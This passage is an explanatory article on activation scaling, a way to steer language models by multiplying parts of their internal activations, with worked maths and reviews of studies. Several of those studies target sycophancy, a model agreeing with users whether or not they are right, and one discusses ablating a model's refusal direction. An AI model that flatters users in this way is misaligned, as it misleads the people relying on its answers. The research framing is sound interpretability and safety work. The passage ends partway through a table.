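# Steering language models by scaling subspaces of their activations, without fine-tuning

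## What it means to scale part of a model's activations

Activation scaling changes how a trained language model behaves while it runs. As the model computes its output, it produces a series of intermediate vectors (lists of numbers) called activations. The method multiplies one part of some of these vectors by a chosen number. The rest of each vector stays the same, as do the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Activation scaling is one kind of activation steering, a family of methods that alter behaviour by editing activations. The best-known kind adds a fixed vector instead of multiplying.

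Activation scaling is called post-hoc because it comes after training has ended. It also works without fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, an algorithm trains the model further by running it on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Activation scaling leaves the model unchanged and adds only a small set of numbers. Somebody still has to choose which part of the activations to multiply and by how much, and choosing well may take a good deal of data.

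### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the later work on steering relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the current stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

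Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several heads. Each head carries information from one token position to another and adds its output to the stream independently of the other heads. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the values of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and a neuron with the value 2 on some token adds twice that vector to the stream.

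"Activation" here means any such vector at one layer and one token position, whether it is the stream, the output of a head or the neuron values inside an MLP. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, a single head often works with 64 or 128, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A state-space model such as Mamba carries a fixed-size recurrent state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens, and one can scale parts of that state in the same way.

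### Subspaces and projection

A subspace is a set of directions within an activation vector. It can be a single coordinate (such as the 17th number in the vector), a single direction that mixes many coordinates, or several directions together with all their combinations. Directions matter more than coordinates in the residual stream because individual coordinates are not natural units there. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior.

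The reason to expect a subspace to matter is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as approximately straight directions in activation space. It holds only for some concepts. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) mention a known exception, the days of the week, which form a circle.

The projection of an activation h onto a subspace, written Ph, is the part of h that lies in the subspace. For a single direction d of length 1, the formula is Ph = d(dᵀh). The number dᵀh measures how far h extends along d, and is negative if h points the opposite way. Multiplying d by this number gives the projection. For several perpendicular directions of length 1, the projection is Ph = UUᵀh, where U is the matrix whose columns are those directions. The remainder, h − Ph, is perpendicular to the subspace.

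### The operation

Scaling the projection by a factor s gives a new activation h':

h' = h + (s − 1)Ph

An equivalent form is h' = (h − Ph) + sPh, which makes it clearer that the leftover part, h − Ph, is unchanged. Setting s = 1 changes nothing. Setting s = 0 removes the projection, which is a form of ablation (removing a component to see what changes). Values between 0 and 1 weaken the projection, and values above 1 amplify it. A negative s reverses its direction.

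If an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the subspace is the first axis, then Ph = (3, 0). Doubling this component of h gives (6, 4). The table shows the same operations on two other activations, with the result of adding the fixed vector (3, 0) instead in the last row.

| Operation | h = (3, 4) | h = (−1, 4) | h = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale with s = 2 | (6, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0, 4) |
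| Scale with s = 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Scale with s = −1 | (−3, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Add (3, 0) | (6, 4) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) |

Researchers have tried all of these settings on real models. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in sentences. For each of many facts, such as the capital of Ireland, they found about four MLP neurons that seemed to represent it. Setting those neurons to zero (s = 0) lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them (s = 2) raised it by 31%. When they instead chose neurons with large values, the same two operations changed the probability by less than 2%, so the effect depended almost entirely on which neurons they scaled.

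Multiplying an attention head's output by a negative factor makes it count against the answer it used to support, whereas a factor of s = 0 only removes the head's contribution. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts containing a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, they found one attention head that pushed towards the memorised answer, Warsaw. Of the factors they tried on this head, −0.7 was the best at making the model follow the prompt. With that factor, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time over the whole set of country and city pairs.

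Papers define the "strength" of scaling differently, so a strength of 1 can mean doubling the scaled part, removing it completely or leaving it unchanged. Glass and colleagues use a number a, setting the factor s to 1 + a to amplify and 1 − a to suppress. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do the same for subspaces in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, using the letter α, but for single neurons their α is the factor itself.

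### Scaling compared with adding

Additive steering computes h' = h + cv, where v is a fixed vector and c is the steering strength, so it moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Scaling moves each activation by an amount proportional to its component in the scaled subspace. For example, adding 3 to the first coordinate of h = (3, 4) and doubling that coordinate both give (6, 4). On h = (−1, 4), the same two operations move the first coordinate in opposite directions, with adding raising it to 2 and doubling lowering it to −2. On h = (0, 4), scaling the first coordinate by any factor has no effect.

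Scaling strengthens a component already present in the activations and keeps its sign, so it cannot create one that is absent. Glass and colleagues make the same point about their amplification method, and their experiment on brevity is consistent with it. They found a direction that separates prompts asking for short answers from prompts asking for long ones, then amplified it in five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Average response length fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. But every test prompt ended with an instruction to be very brief, so the activations presumably already contained a brevity component to amplify. The result is evidence that scaling can make a model follow such an instruction more strongly, but we can infer little from it about prompts that never mention length.

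The effect of scaling also depends on the component's sign. Suppose that honest answers have a positive component along a direction and flattering answers have a negative one. Adding a positive multiple of the direction moves all the activations towards honesty, whereas doubling the component moves the two groups further apart and makes the flattering activations more extreme. Scaling therefore pushes behaviour one way across many inputs only if the component has the same sign on most of them, or if later layers respond to its size regardless of sign. One can check the sign in advance by recording dᵀh over a sample of prompts.

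### Scaling the distance from a mean

Zero is often a poor reference point. If the first coordinate is around 2 on ordinary text, setting it to 0 produces an activation that the later layers rarely receive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection to ablating a direction. It argues that the resulting activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

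The centred version of scaling answers this by measuring from a mean activation m:

h' = h + (s − 1)P(h − m)

In centred scaling, s = 0 replaces the projection with its average value, and s = 2 doubles its distance from the average. With m = (2, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (4, 4) under doubling and (2, 4) under s = 0. The activation (1, 4) becomes (0, 4) under doubling, because its first coordinate is below the average even though it is positive. Multiplying out the formula shows that centred scaling equals plain scaling plus the fixed vector (1 − s)Pm, so it combines scaling with additive steering. It can change an activation that has no component in the subspace, and it leaves an activation unchanged if its component is exactly average.

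*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of centred scaling to control sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The subspace has 100 or 150 dimensions, depending on the model. The method multiplies the part of h − m inside the subspace by β² and the part outside it by β, which is equivalent to centred scaling with s = β followed by multiplying the whole centred vector by β. Here m is the average difference between activations on paired sycophantic and honest prompts, not an average activation, so the method does not quite scale distance from the typical state. Across three models, β above 1 made answers more honest and β below 1 made them more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues present this as an observed effect, since the formula only stretches or shrinks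 the component and does not explain why stretching should favour honesty.

### What normalisation does to the change

Before an attention block or an MLP uses the stream, a normalising layer brings the vector to a standard size. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of all of them, then multiplies it by a learned constant. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, show that rescaling the whole input doesn't change the output, because the root mean square is rescaled by the same factor and the two cancel. The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, has the same property. Multiplying an entire vector by a positive number just before such a layer therefore doesn't change the layer's output, and multiplying by a negative number only flips the signs of the normalised values.

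Unlike scaling the whole vector, scaling part of it changes its proportions. Leaving out the learned constants, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). Doubling only the first number gives (6, 4), which RMSNorm turns into about (1.18, 0.78). The first output is 39% larger rather than twice as large, and the second is 31% smaller even though its input didn't change. At s = 10, the result is about (1.40, 0.19), with the first number close to its upper limit of 1.41. Past some point, a larger factor mostly shrinks everything else.

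In a real model, normalisation offsets less of the scaling at first, because one direction usually makes up a small share of a large vector. If the projection accounts for a share f of the squared length of h, scaling it by s multiplies the squared length by 1 + (s² − 1)f. With f at 1%, doubling the projection lengthens the vector by only 1.5%, so the component leaves the normalising layer at 1.97 times its old value.

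The cancellation is also only partial in the middle of a model. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer design of GPT-2 and Pythia, in which each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and its output is added to the original stream. Doubling the whole stream therefore leaves the next block's output unchanged, but makes that output half as large relative to the stream. Chen and colleagues' extra factor of β on the whole centred vector probably has a similar effect.

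### Changing activations at run time or in the weights

The usual tool for editing activations is a forward hook, a small function that a programmer attaches to one module of the model. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the library calls the hook every time a module has computed its output and passes the output to it. If the hook returns a new value, that value replaces the output, and all later computation starts from it. For scaling, the hook computes Ph, multiplies it by s − 1, adds the result to h and returns the sum. Removing the hook restores the original model. (That page covers the global version, which applies to all modules and which PyTorch intends for debugging. A related function attaches a hook to a single module.)

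A model generates text one token at a time and runs its layers again for each token, so the hook acts at every step. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for additive steering, in which hooks on three layers apply the change at every token position throughout generation. Hooks are also available in software that serves models to many users. For example, *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a plug-in for the vLLM serving engine that lets each request set its own steering method, strength and layers.

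For the output of a linear map, one can make exactly the same change permanently in the weights. Suppose that a matrix W turns an input x into h = Wx. Then

h' = Wx + (s − 1)PWx = (I + (s − 1)P)Wx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Replacing W with (I + (s − 1)P)W gives the same output as the hook for every possible x, at no extra cost per token. If the map also has a bias, a constant vector b that it adds to Wx, then b needs the same multiplication. The change to the matrix, (s − 1)PW, has a rank no higher than the number of dimensions in the subspace, so scaling one direction makes a rank-one change. LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning, also makes low-rank changes, but it learns them by training, whereas here they follow from W, P and s.

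Additive steering is equivalent to changing a layer's bias rather than its weight matrix, since adding a fixed vector to Wx + b is the same as changing b (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why Steering Works*). Glass and colleagues write that an added offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of the matrix W, but the offset can be absorbed into the bias if the layer has one or can be given one. Centred scaling changes both the matrix and the bias.

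Not every rank-one edit is a scaling. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) strengthens refusal of harmful requests by replacing W with W + αdw̄ᵀ, where d is a refusal direction and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. Glass and colleagues cite this work for their amplification formula, but the two edits differ. Abu Shairah and colleagues add an amount along d that depends on the average of all the output's coordinates, not on how much of d the output already contains.

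The effect of scaling also depends on where the edit is made. A hook on an MLP's output scales only what that MLP has just computed, while a hook on the residual stream scales everything that has accumulated there. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) draws this distinction for linear changes in general: a change made before the block's output is added to the stream can depend only on that output, while one made afterward can depend on the whole stream. If someone edits every matrix that adds to the stream, each contribution is scaled by s once. If someone instead hooks the stream after each of 32 layers, a component already present at the first hook is scaled 32 times, so even s = 1.1 multiplies it by about 21, before counting how the later layers respond. Only complete removal (s = 0) avoids this compounding, because multiplying by zero again changes nothing. Even with the weight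 edit, doubling the brevity direction uniformly produced degenerate text in Glass and colleagues' preliminary tests, so they set a separate strength for each layer.

### Where the method comes from

Additive steering and scaling developed in parallel. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, groups the methods into families. One family uses activation addition or contrasts between activations, and includes Activation Addition (Turner et al., 2023). Another uses linear directions derived from a model's internal representations, and includes Inference-Time Intervention (Li et al., 2023) and Representation Engineering (Zou et al., 2023). A further family, based on optimisation or intervention, includes both latent steering vectors (Subramani et al., 2022) and activation scaling. Scaling began with single components, namely neurons (Dai et al., 2021) and attention heads (Yu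 et al., 2023). Stoehr et al. (2024) generalised scaling by using one multiplier for each of many places in the model, and compared it directly with adding vectors. Scaling a chosen subspace (Chen et al., 2026; Glass et al., 2026; Wang et al., 2026) has been studied for much less time than additive steering. Most experiments on either approach use open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

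## Choosing which parts of the model to scale

The scaling formula works for any part of an activation, from a layer's entire output down to a single number. LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open model used in many steering papers, has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about 350,000 MLP neurons, and its residual stream contains infinitely many directions. Scaling a small part can change one behaviour without disturbing many others. But there are more small parts to choose from, so it takes more data to tell which are useful and which only look useful by chance.

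### Whole layer outputs

The simplest target is the full output that an attention block or MLP adds to the residual stream. A hook multiplies that vector by s, without fitting a subspace. The only choices are which layers to scale and by how much. Stoehr and colleagues' method learns the multipliers by gradient descent.

The drawback of scaling a whole block is that the factor amplifies everything in its output. On a given token, that may include information about grammar, topic and tone as well as the behaviour of interest.

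### Attention heads

An attention head computes a vector, 128 numbers long in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and an output matrix maps it into the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by s scales everything the head adds to the stream, without scaling the other heads. Researchers find heads to scale by removing them one at a time, by training classifiers on their outputs, or by looking at which words they promote. Yu and colleagues used the last method to find the head they multiplied by −0.7.

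Some of the best evidence for choosing heads over larger blocks comes from additive steering. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then expressed doubt about the answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to detect when a model was about to abandon a correct answer. Each probe also gives a direction, which they steered against in different parts of the model. The table shows how often the models answered correctly after being challenged.

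| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction, MLP | 45.1% | 42.0% |

The MLP probes were very accurate (97.3% at the best layer of Gemma-3-4B), but steering along their directions worked worse than steering along random ones in both models. A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but later layers may not use it the way the probe does. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a component unless an intervention confirms the choice.

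For attention heads, the probe directions clearly outperformed random ones. Only a few heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal, and they attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt. Scaling those heads might not work equally well, because the effect of scaling depends on the sign and size of each head's existing output.

### MLP neurons

Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, multiplying the neuron's value by s multiplies everything it adds to the stream by s.

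For years, many researchers thought neurons were poor targets because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name John on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

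This is encouraging for scaling, since amplifying a neuron will rarely amplify a second, unrelated concept on the same token. But it can still have unwanted effects in other contexts. For example, doubling the John neuron to change answers about the Bible would also change answers about password cracking.

In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron's output vector acts as the steering vector, and the context determines how much of it the model adds. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what it contributes. Neither approach needed labelled examples, and the chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods.

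That comparison uses the neurons' output vectors on their own, as ordinary steering vectors, so it supports adding more directly than scaling. Adding and scaling can have opposite effects. The John neuron promotes the name when its value is negative, that is, when it adds the reverse of its output vector. Doubling that negative value strengthens John, while adding the output vector would weaken it.

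The tests in Part 1 that switch neurons off scale them by s = 0. They show that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Dai and colleagues found that changing about four neurons per fact lowered the probability of the answer by 29%. The two results are compatible, because an answer can still be the most likely one after a drop of that size.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied how many neurons matter on a given token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest firings, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. Scaling a neuron probably also has most of its effect on the few tokens where it fires most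 strongly.

The number of neurons needed can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. If a handful of neurons controls a behaviour in a small model, many more may therefore control it in a large one.

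### Selecting neurons with a classifier

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues select neurons by training a classifier to separate examples that show a behaviour from examples that do not. They do this for two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition. A penalty on the total size of the classifier's weights drives most of them to exactly zero, and the neurons with the largest positive weights become the candidates for scaling.

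The classifier can use either of two measurements. One is the neuron's activation. The other is its normalised output contribution, the share of the MLP's output that the neuron accounts for. If u is the vector that one neuron adds and m is the sum over all neurons in the layer, then the contribution is

ν = (u · m) / ‖m‖²

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if a neuron adds (3, 0) and the whole MLP adds (3, 4), then ν = 9/25 = 0.36. The contributions of all the neurons sum to 1, and a neuron that works against the rest has a negative one.

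Multiplying the neuron by s multiplies the output's component along its original direction by 1 + (s − 1)ν, so doubling the neuron in the example increases that component by 36%. A neuron with a high activation can still contribute almost nothing to the output, so it may be a good sign of the behaviour but a weak way to change it. Scaling a neuron with a large contribution is guaranteed to change the MLP's output substantially, but it may not change the behaviour.

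### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each value aᵢ by a fixed direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to approximate h:

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ...

Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises the use of many features at once. A small set of active features then accounts for the activation on any one token, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal. The full list of features is much longer than the activation. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has about 16,000 features for an activation of 2,304 numbers. Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept, even where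 neurons mix several.

To scale feature i, one computes

h' = h + (s − 1)aᵢdᵢ

This resembles scaling the projection onto dᵢ, but aᵢ comes from the encoder and can differ from the projection. Feature directions overlap, since there are more of them than dimensions. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, and only the second feature is active, with a value of 10. The activation's projection onto the first direction is still 3, so doubling that projection would add 3 units of a concept that is absent. Doubling the first feature's value adds nothing, because that value is zero.

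The approximation is never exact, and the difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. The formula above keeps this error because it adds only the change to the original h. Another approach is to multiply the feature values and replace h with the decoder's output, but this discards the error and so alters the model even when s = 1. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing activations with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time typically made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

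Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, scaled SAE features to make a model safer. This was a supporting experiment, and their main method is a form of fine-tuning. They identified 50 safety-related features at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B by comparing feature values on safe and unsafe responses. They then gave the model harmful requests, multiplied all 50 features by a factor from 0 to 2.5, and rated the responses with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. Average toxicity fell from 0.42 at a factor of 1 to 0.28 at 2.5. Factors below 1 raised toxicity.

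Wang, Ma and colleagues rebuilt the activation with the decoder and do not mention adding the reconstruction error back. If they left it out and used the unmodified model as their baseline, the other settings combined the effect of scaling with the effect of losing the error. Losing the error alone cannot easily explain why toxicity moved in opposite directions for high and low factors, so the features probably had some effect.

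It is less clear how specific that influence was, because the paper reports no comparison with 50 random features and no check of fluency at each factor. Incoherent text can receive a low toxicity score, and so can a polite answer that complies with a harmful request. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem for the paper's conclusion that these features control safety behaviour.

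A feature's description doesn't reliably show whether scaling it will steer the model. In a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model's response to a given prompt when they multiplied it by a negative factor. One group, for a question about the colour of a sapphire, contained three features that all seemed like they might represent blue.

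Training an SAE takes a lot of text and computing power, but trained SAEs are publicly available for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. With one of these, a researcher only needs to gather contrasting examples and test the features that differ between them.

### Directions and small subspaces fitted from data

Someone without a suitable SAE can fit a subspace directly. The most common method is to collect activations on two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. The difference is a single direction, which can be scaled using the ordinary formula with Ph.

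One direction may miss part of a behaviour. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that if a behaviour occupies r dimensions, the average difference recovers the subspace with an error of √(r − 1), however much data one collects. The error arises because one direction cannot cover r dimensions. They present this result as an advantage of SAEs, which can supply several directions at once, but it doesn't count against other methods that also fit several.

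Principal component analysis (PCA), one such method, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* applies PCA to the neurons that its classifier selected, and compares scaling those neurons' activations with amplifying their projection onto the leading components.

The two operations change the same neurons differently. Suppose two neurons usually rise and fall together, so the first component gives them equal weight. On some token, their values measured from the average are (3, 1), and the projection onto the component is (2, 2). Doubling the projection gives (5, 3), while doubling both neurons gives (6, 2). Amplifying the component strengthens only the pattern the neurons share and leaves the difference between them at 2, whereas doubling the neurons also doubles the difference.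 If the components cover every dimension of the selected neurons, the two operations are identical apart from the choice of reference point.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that a few components were enough to describe both sycophancy and repetition within the selected neurons, across 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. But PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and the largest variation may come from topic or length rather than the behaviour. The researchers therefore check the components against two directions computed using the labels. One comes from the classifier's weights. The other, the Fisher direction, is the difference between the two groups' averages, adjusted to give less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each group.

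One can also separate the direction that determines the size of the change from the direction in which the activation moves:

h' = h + c(wᵀh)d

The model's activation along w determines the size of the change along d. If w and d are the same unit vector, this is ordinary scaling with s = 1 + c. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that a widely discussed weight edit is close to this form. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the edit to improve the maths performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tended to get stuck in loops. The edit moves activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation. Training w while keeping d fixed improved the results further, which suggests that the best direction to measure can differ from the best direction to change.

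The data for d came from short synthetic examples with and without repetition. According to ZhiW, these worked substantially better than Qwen's own responses. This may be because the short pairs differ in little besides the repetition, whereas Qwen's responses differ in many other ways that also affect the average.

The effect of a fitted direction may also change with its size. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the result shows that it is possible but not that it is common. Scaling could have the same problem, since it makes the component larger on some inputs than on others. A direction that works at s = 1.5 may do something unrelated at s = 4.

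### Does changing less work better?

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that it does. Their method, AUSteer, scales at most 100 individual coordinates of attention head outputs or MLP outputs. In the MLP version, these are coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, not the MLP neurons described above.

AUSteer chooses coordinates by taking up to 1,000 pairs of good and bad responses and counting how often each coordinate is higher on the good response. It ranks coordinates by how consistently they differ, in either direction. Counting makes layers comparable, whereas average differences tend to favour later layers, where activations are larger. Results with 300 to 500 pairs were about as good as with 1,000.

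The factor for each coordinate is 1 + αr if the coordinate is usually higher on good responses and 1 − αr if it is usually lower, where r is the proportion of pairs that agree and α is the overall strength. On five reasoning and maths benchmarks, the MLP version raised average accuracy more than SADI, the strongest competing method, which edits whole heads.

| Model | No steering | SADI | AUSteer, MLP version |
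|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.2% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.8% | 81.5% |

Tests on Gemma2-9B-it show that the gain from AUSteer depends much more on which coordinates it changes than on how few. With randomly chosen coordinates, accuracy was 79.1%, less than a point above the unsteered model. Feng and colleagues also compared scaling directly with adding, which is rarely done. Adding a fixed vector to the selected coordinates gave accuracy 1.9 points lower than scaling them.

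A separate experiment on LLaMA2-7B-Chat gives a more dramatic example, but the evidence is weaker. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, changing one coordinate of a head raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 73.7% when SADI changed the whole head. Feng and colleagues chose that coordinate as the best of 32, and they seem to have compared all 32 on the same 3,270 questions they used to report accuracy. Choosing the best this way tends to overstate its accuracy, and the margin over SADI is under one point.

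AUSteer scales few coordinates, but by large factors. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 50 and r = 0.9, the factor is 46 for a coordinate that AUSteer promotes and −44 for one that it suppresses. At these strengths, the update reverses the sign of the suppressed coordinates, although Feng and colleagues say that it preserves the sign of each activation.

AUSteer's selection rule also ignores the sign of the activation. If a coordinate is −1 on good responses and −3 on bad ones, AUSteer would count it as higher on good responses and amplify it, which moves the −1 towards −3. Checking the average value would catch such cases.

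Work on sycophancy also suggests that editing fewer places works better. When Genadi and colleagues steered one MLP layer of Llama-3.2-3B at a fixed strength, accuracy after the user's challenge rose from 37.2% to 41.5%. With four layers it fell to 36.0%, and accuracy on the first answer dropped from 51.8% to 41.5%. Small targets seem to work better when good evidence supports the choice of target, but the target has to be chosen again for each behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that tasks shared very few coordinates, and that the best number to scale ranged from 2 to 100.

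### Comparing the candidates

The table also includes recurrent channels, the parts of the state that models such as Mamba carry forward from token to token. It lists the settings to choose in addition to the layer.

| Part to scale | Data needed to find it | Settings to choose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer output | None beyond examples for tuning | One factor per layer | Amplifies everything the layer computes |
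| Attention head | Labelled examples, or a test of each head | Which heads, and one factor or one per head | The head may do other jobs on other prompts |
| MLP neuron | Labelled examples, or descriptions of neurons | Which neurons, and usually one shared factor | Too few neurons to control the behaviour, or effects in unrelated contexts |
| Single output coordinate | About 300 to 1,000 contrasting pairs | Number of coordinates and overall strength | Lucky selection and very large factors |
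| SAE feature | A trained SAE, then contrasting examples | Which features, and usually one shared factor | Lost reconstruction error and misleading descriptions |
| Fitted direction or subspace | Two contrasting sets of prompts | Number of dimensions and one factor | Captures topic or length instead of the behaviour |
| Recurrent channel | Examples for testing each channel or group | Which channels, and one or more factors | Changes persist into later tokens |

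## Measuring the causal effect of a subspace

The causal effect of a subspace is the change in a stated output measure when we alter the activations in that subspace and hold everything before them fixed. We need to measure this effect to know whether the subspace is worth scaling. Classifiers, PCA and feature descriptions can suggest candidate subspaces, but they don't measure causal effects.

### Why prediction and variation are not enough

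Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and that the later layers compute 3y. On prompts that produce a certain behaviour the activation is (10, 1), and on other prompts it is (−10, −1). A classifier can predict the behaviour perfectly from either number, and x accounts for 99% of the variance. But on the prompts that produce the behaviour, doubling x leaves the output at 3, whereas doubling y raises it to 6. Ranking the numbers by predictive accuracy therefore gives a tie, and ranking them by variance puts x first, even though only y affects the output.

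Coordinates like x may be why Genadi and colleagues' MLP probes detected sycophancy so well but steered so badly.

Adding dimensions to a subspace can also make it less predictive. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fitted subspaces of different sizes to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A classifier using three dimensions of GPT-2's activations scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 76% of the time. With 32 dimensions, it did so only 62% of the time, because the extra directions varied for reasons unrelated to correctness.

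### The procedure

Measuring causal effects takes four steps:

1. Choose a number, M, that measures the behaviour in the model's output.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record M.
3. Run it again with one candidate altered, and record the change in M.
4. Repeat for every candidate on many prompts, average the changes and rank the candidates.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend using the logit difference as M for short answers. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", M is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. A component that raises both logits equally does not change M.

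Probabilities can distort the ranking. If Mary and John are the only plausible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises Mary's probability from 27% to 73%. Raising it from 5 to 7 raises her probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%, although the logit difference increases by 2 in both cases. The logit difference can also mislead, because a change that simply damages the model may lower the logit of a confident wrong answer and so look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately helps detect this.

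Accuracy misses even more of the effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where the model scored 99.5%, and on arithmetic, where it scored 0%. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, and many could weaken the copying without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks. For a long response, one can add the log-probabilities of all its tokens.

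M should also describe the model's behaviour rather than a classifier's. Cho and colleagues erased the correctness subspace and found that detection fell to chance, which they take as evidence that the subspace is necessary. But the erasure removes exactly the information a linear classifier uses, so the classifier's failure doesn't show that the model needs that information to answer correctly.

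Finally, the hook has to alter the intended activations. Huang found an existing program that was meant to remove one attention head but zeroed a slice of the attention block's output. The output matrix has mixed all the heads together by then, so the slice contains parts of every head. The correct hook zeroes the head's own values before the matrix multiplies them. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the two versions gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the top five heads did not overlap. Scaling the slice instead of zeroing it would have the same problem.

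### Four tests and their costs

The table compares four common ways to alter a candidate. As before, h is the activation, Ph is its projection onto the candidate subspace and m is the mean activation. The vector g is the activation at the same place for a contrasting input. The compute requirements assume one output measure and n candidates.

| Test | Altered activation | What a large change in M suggests | Model runs per prompt |
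|---|---|---|---|
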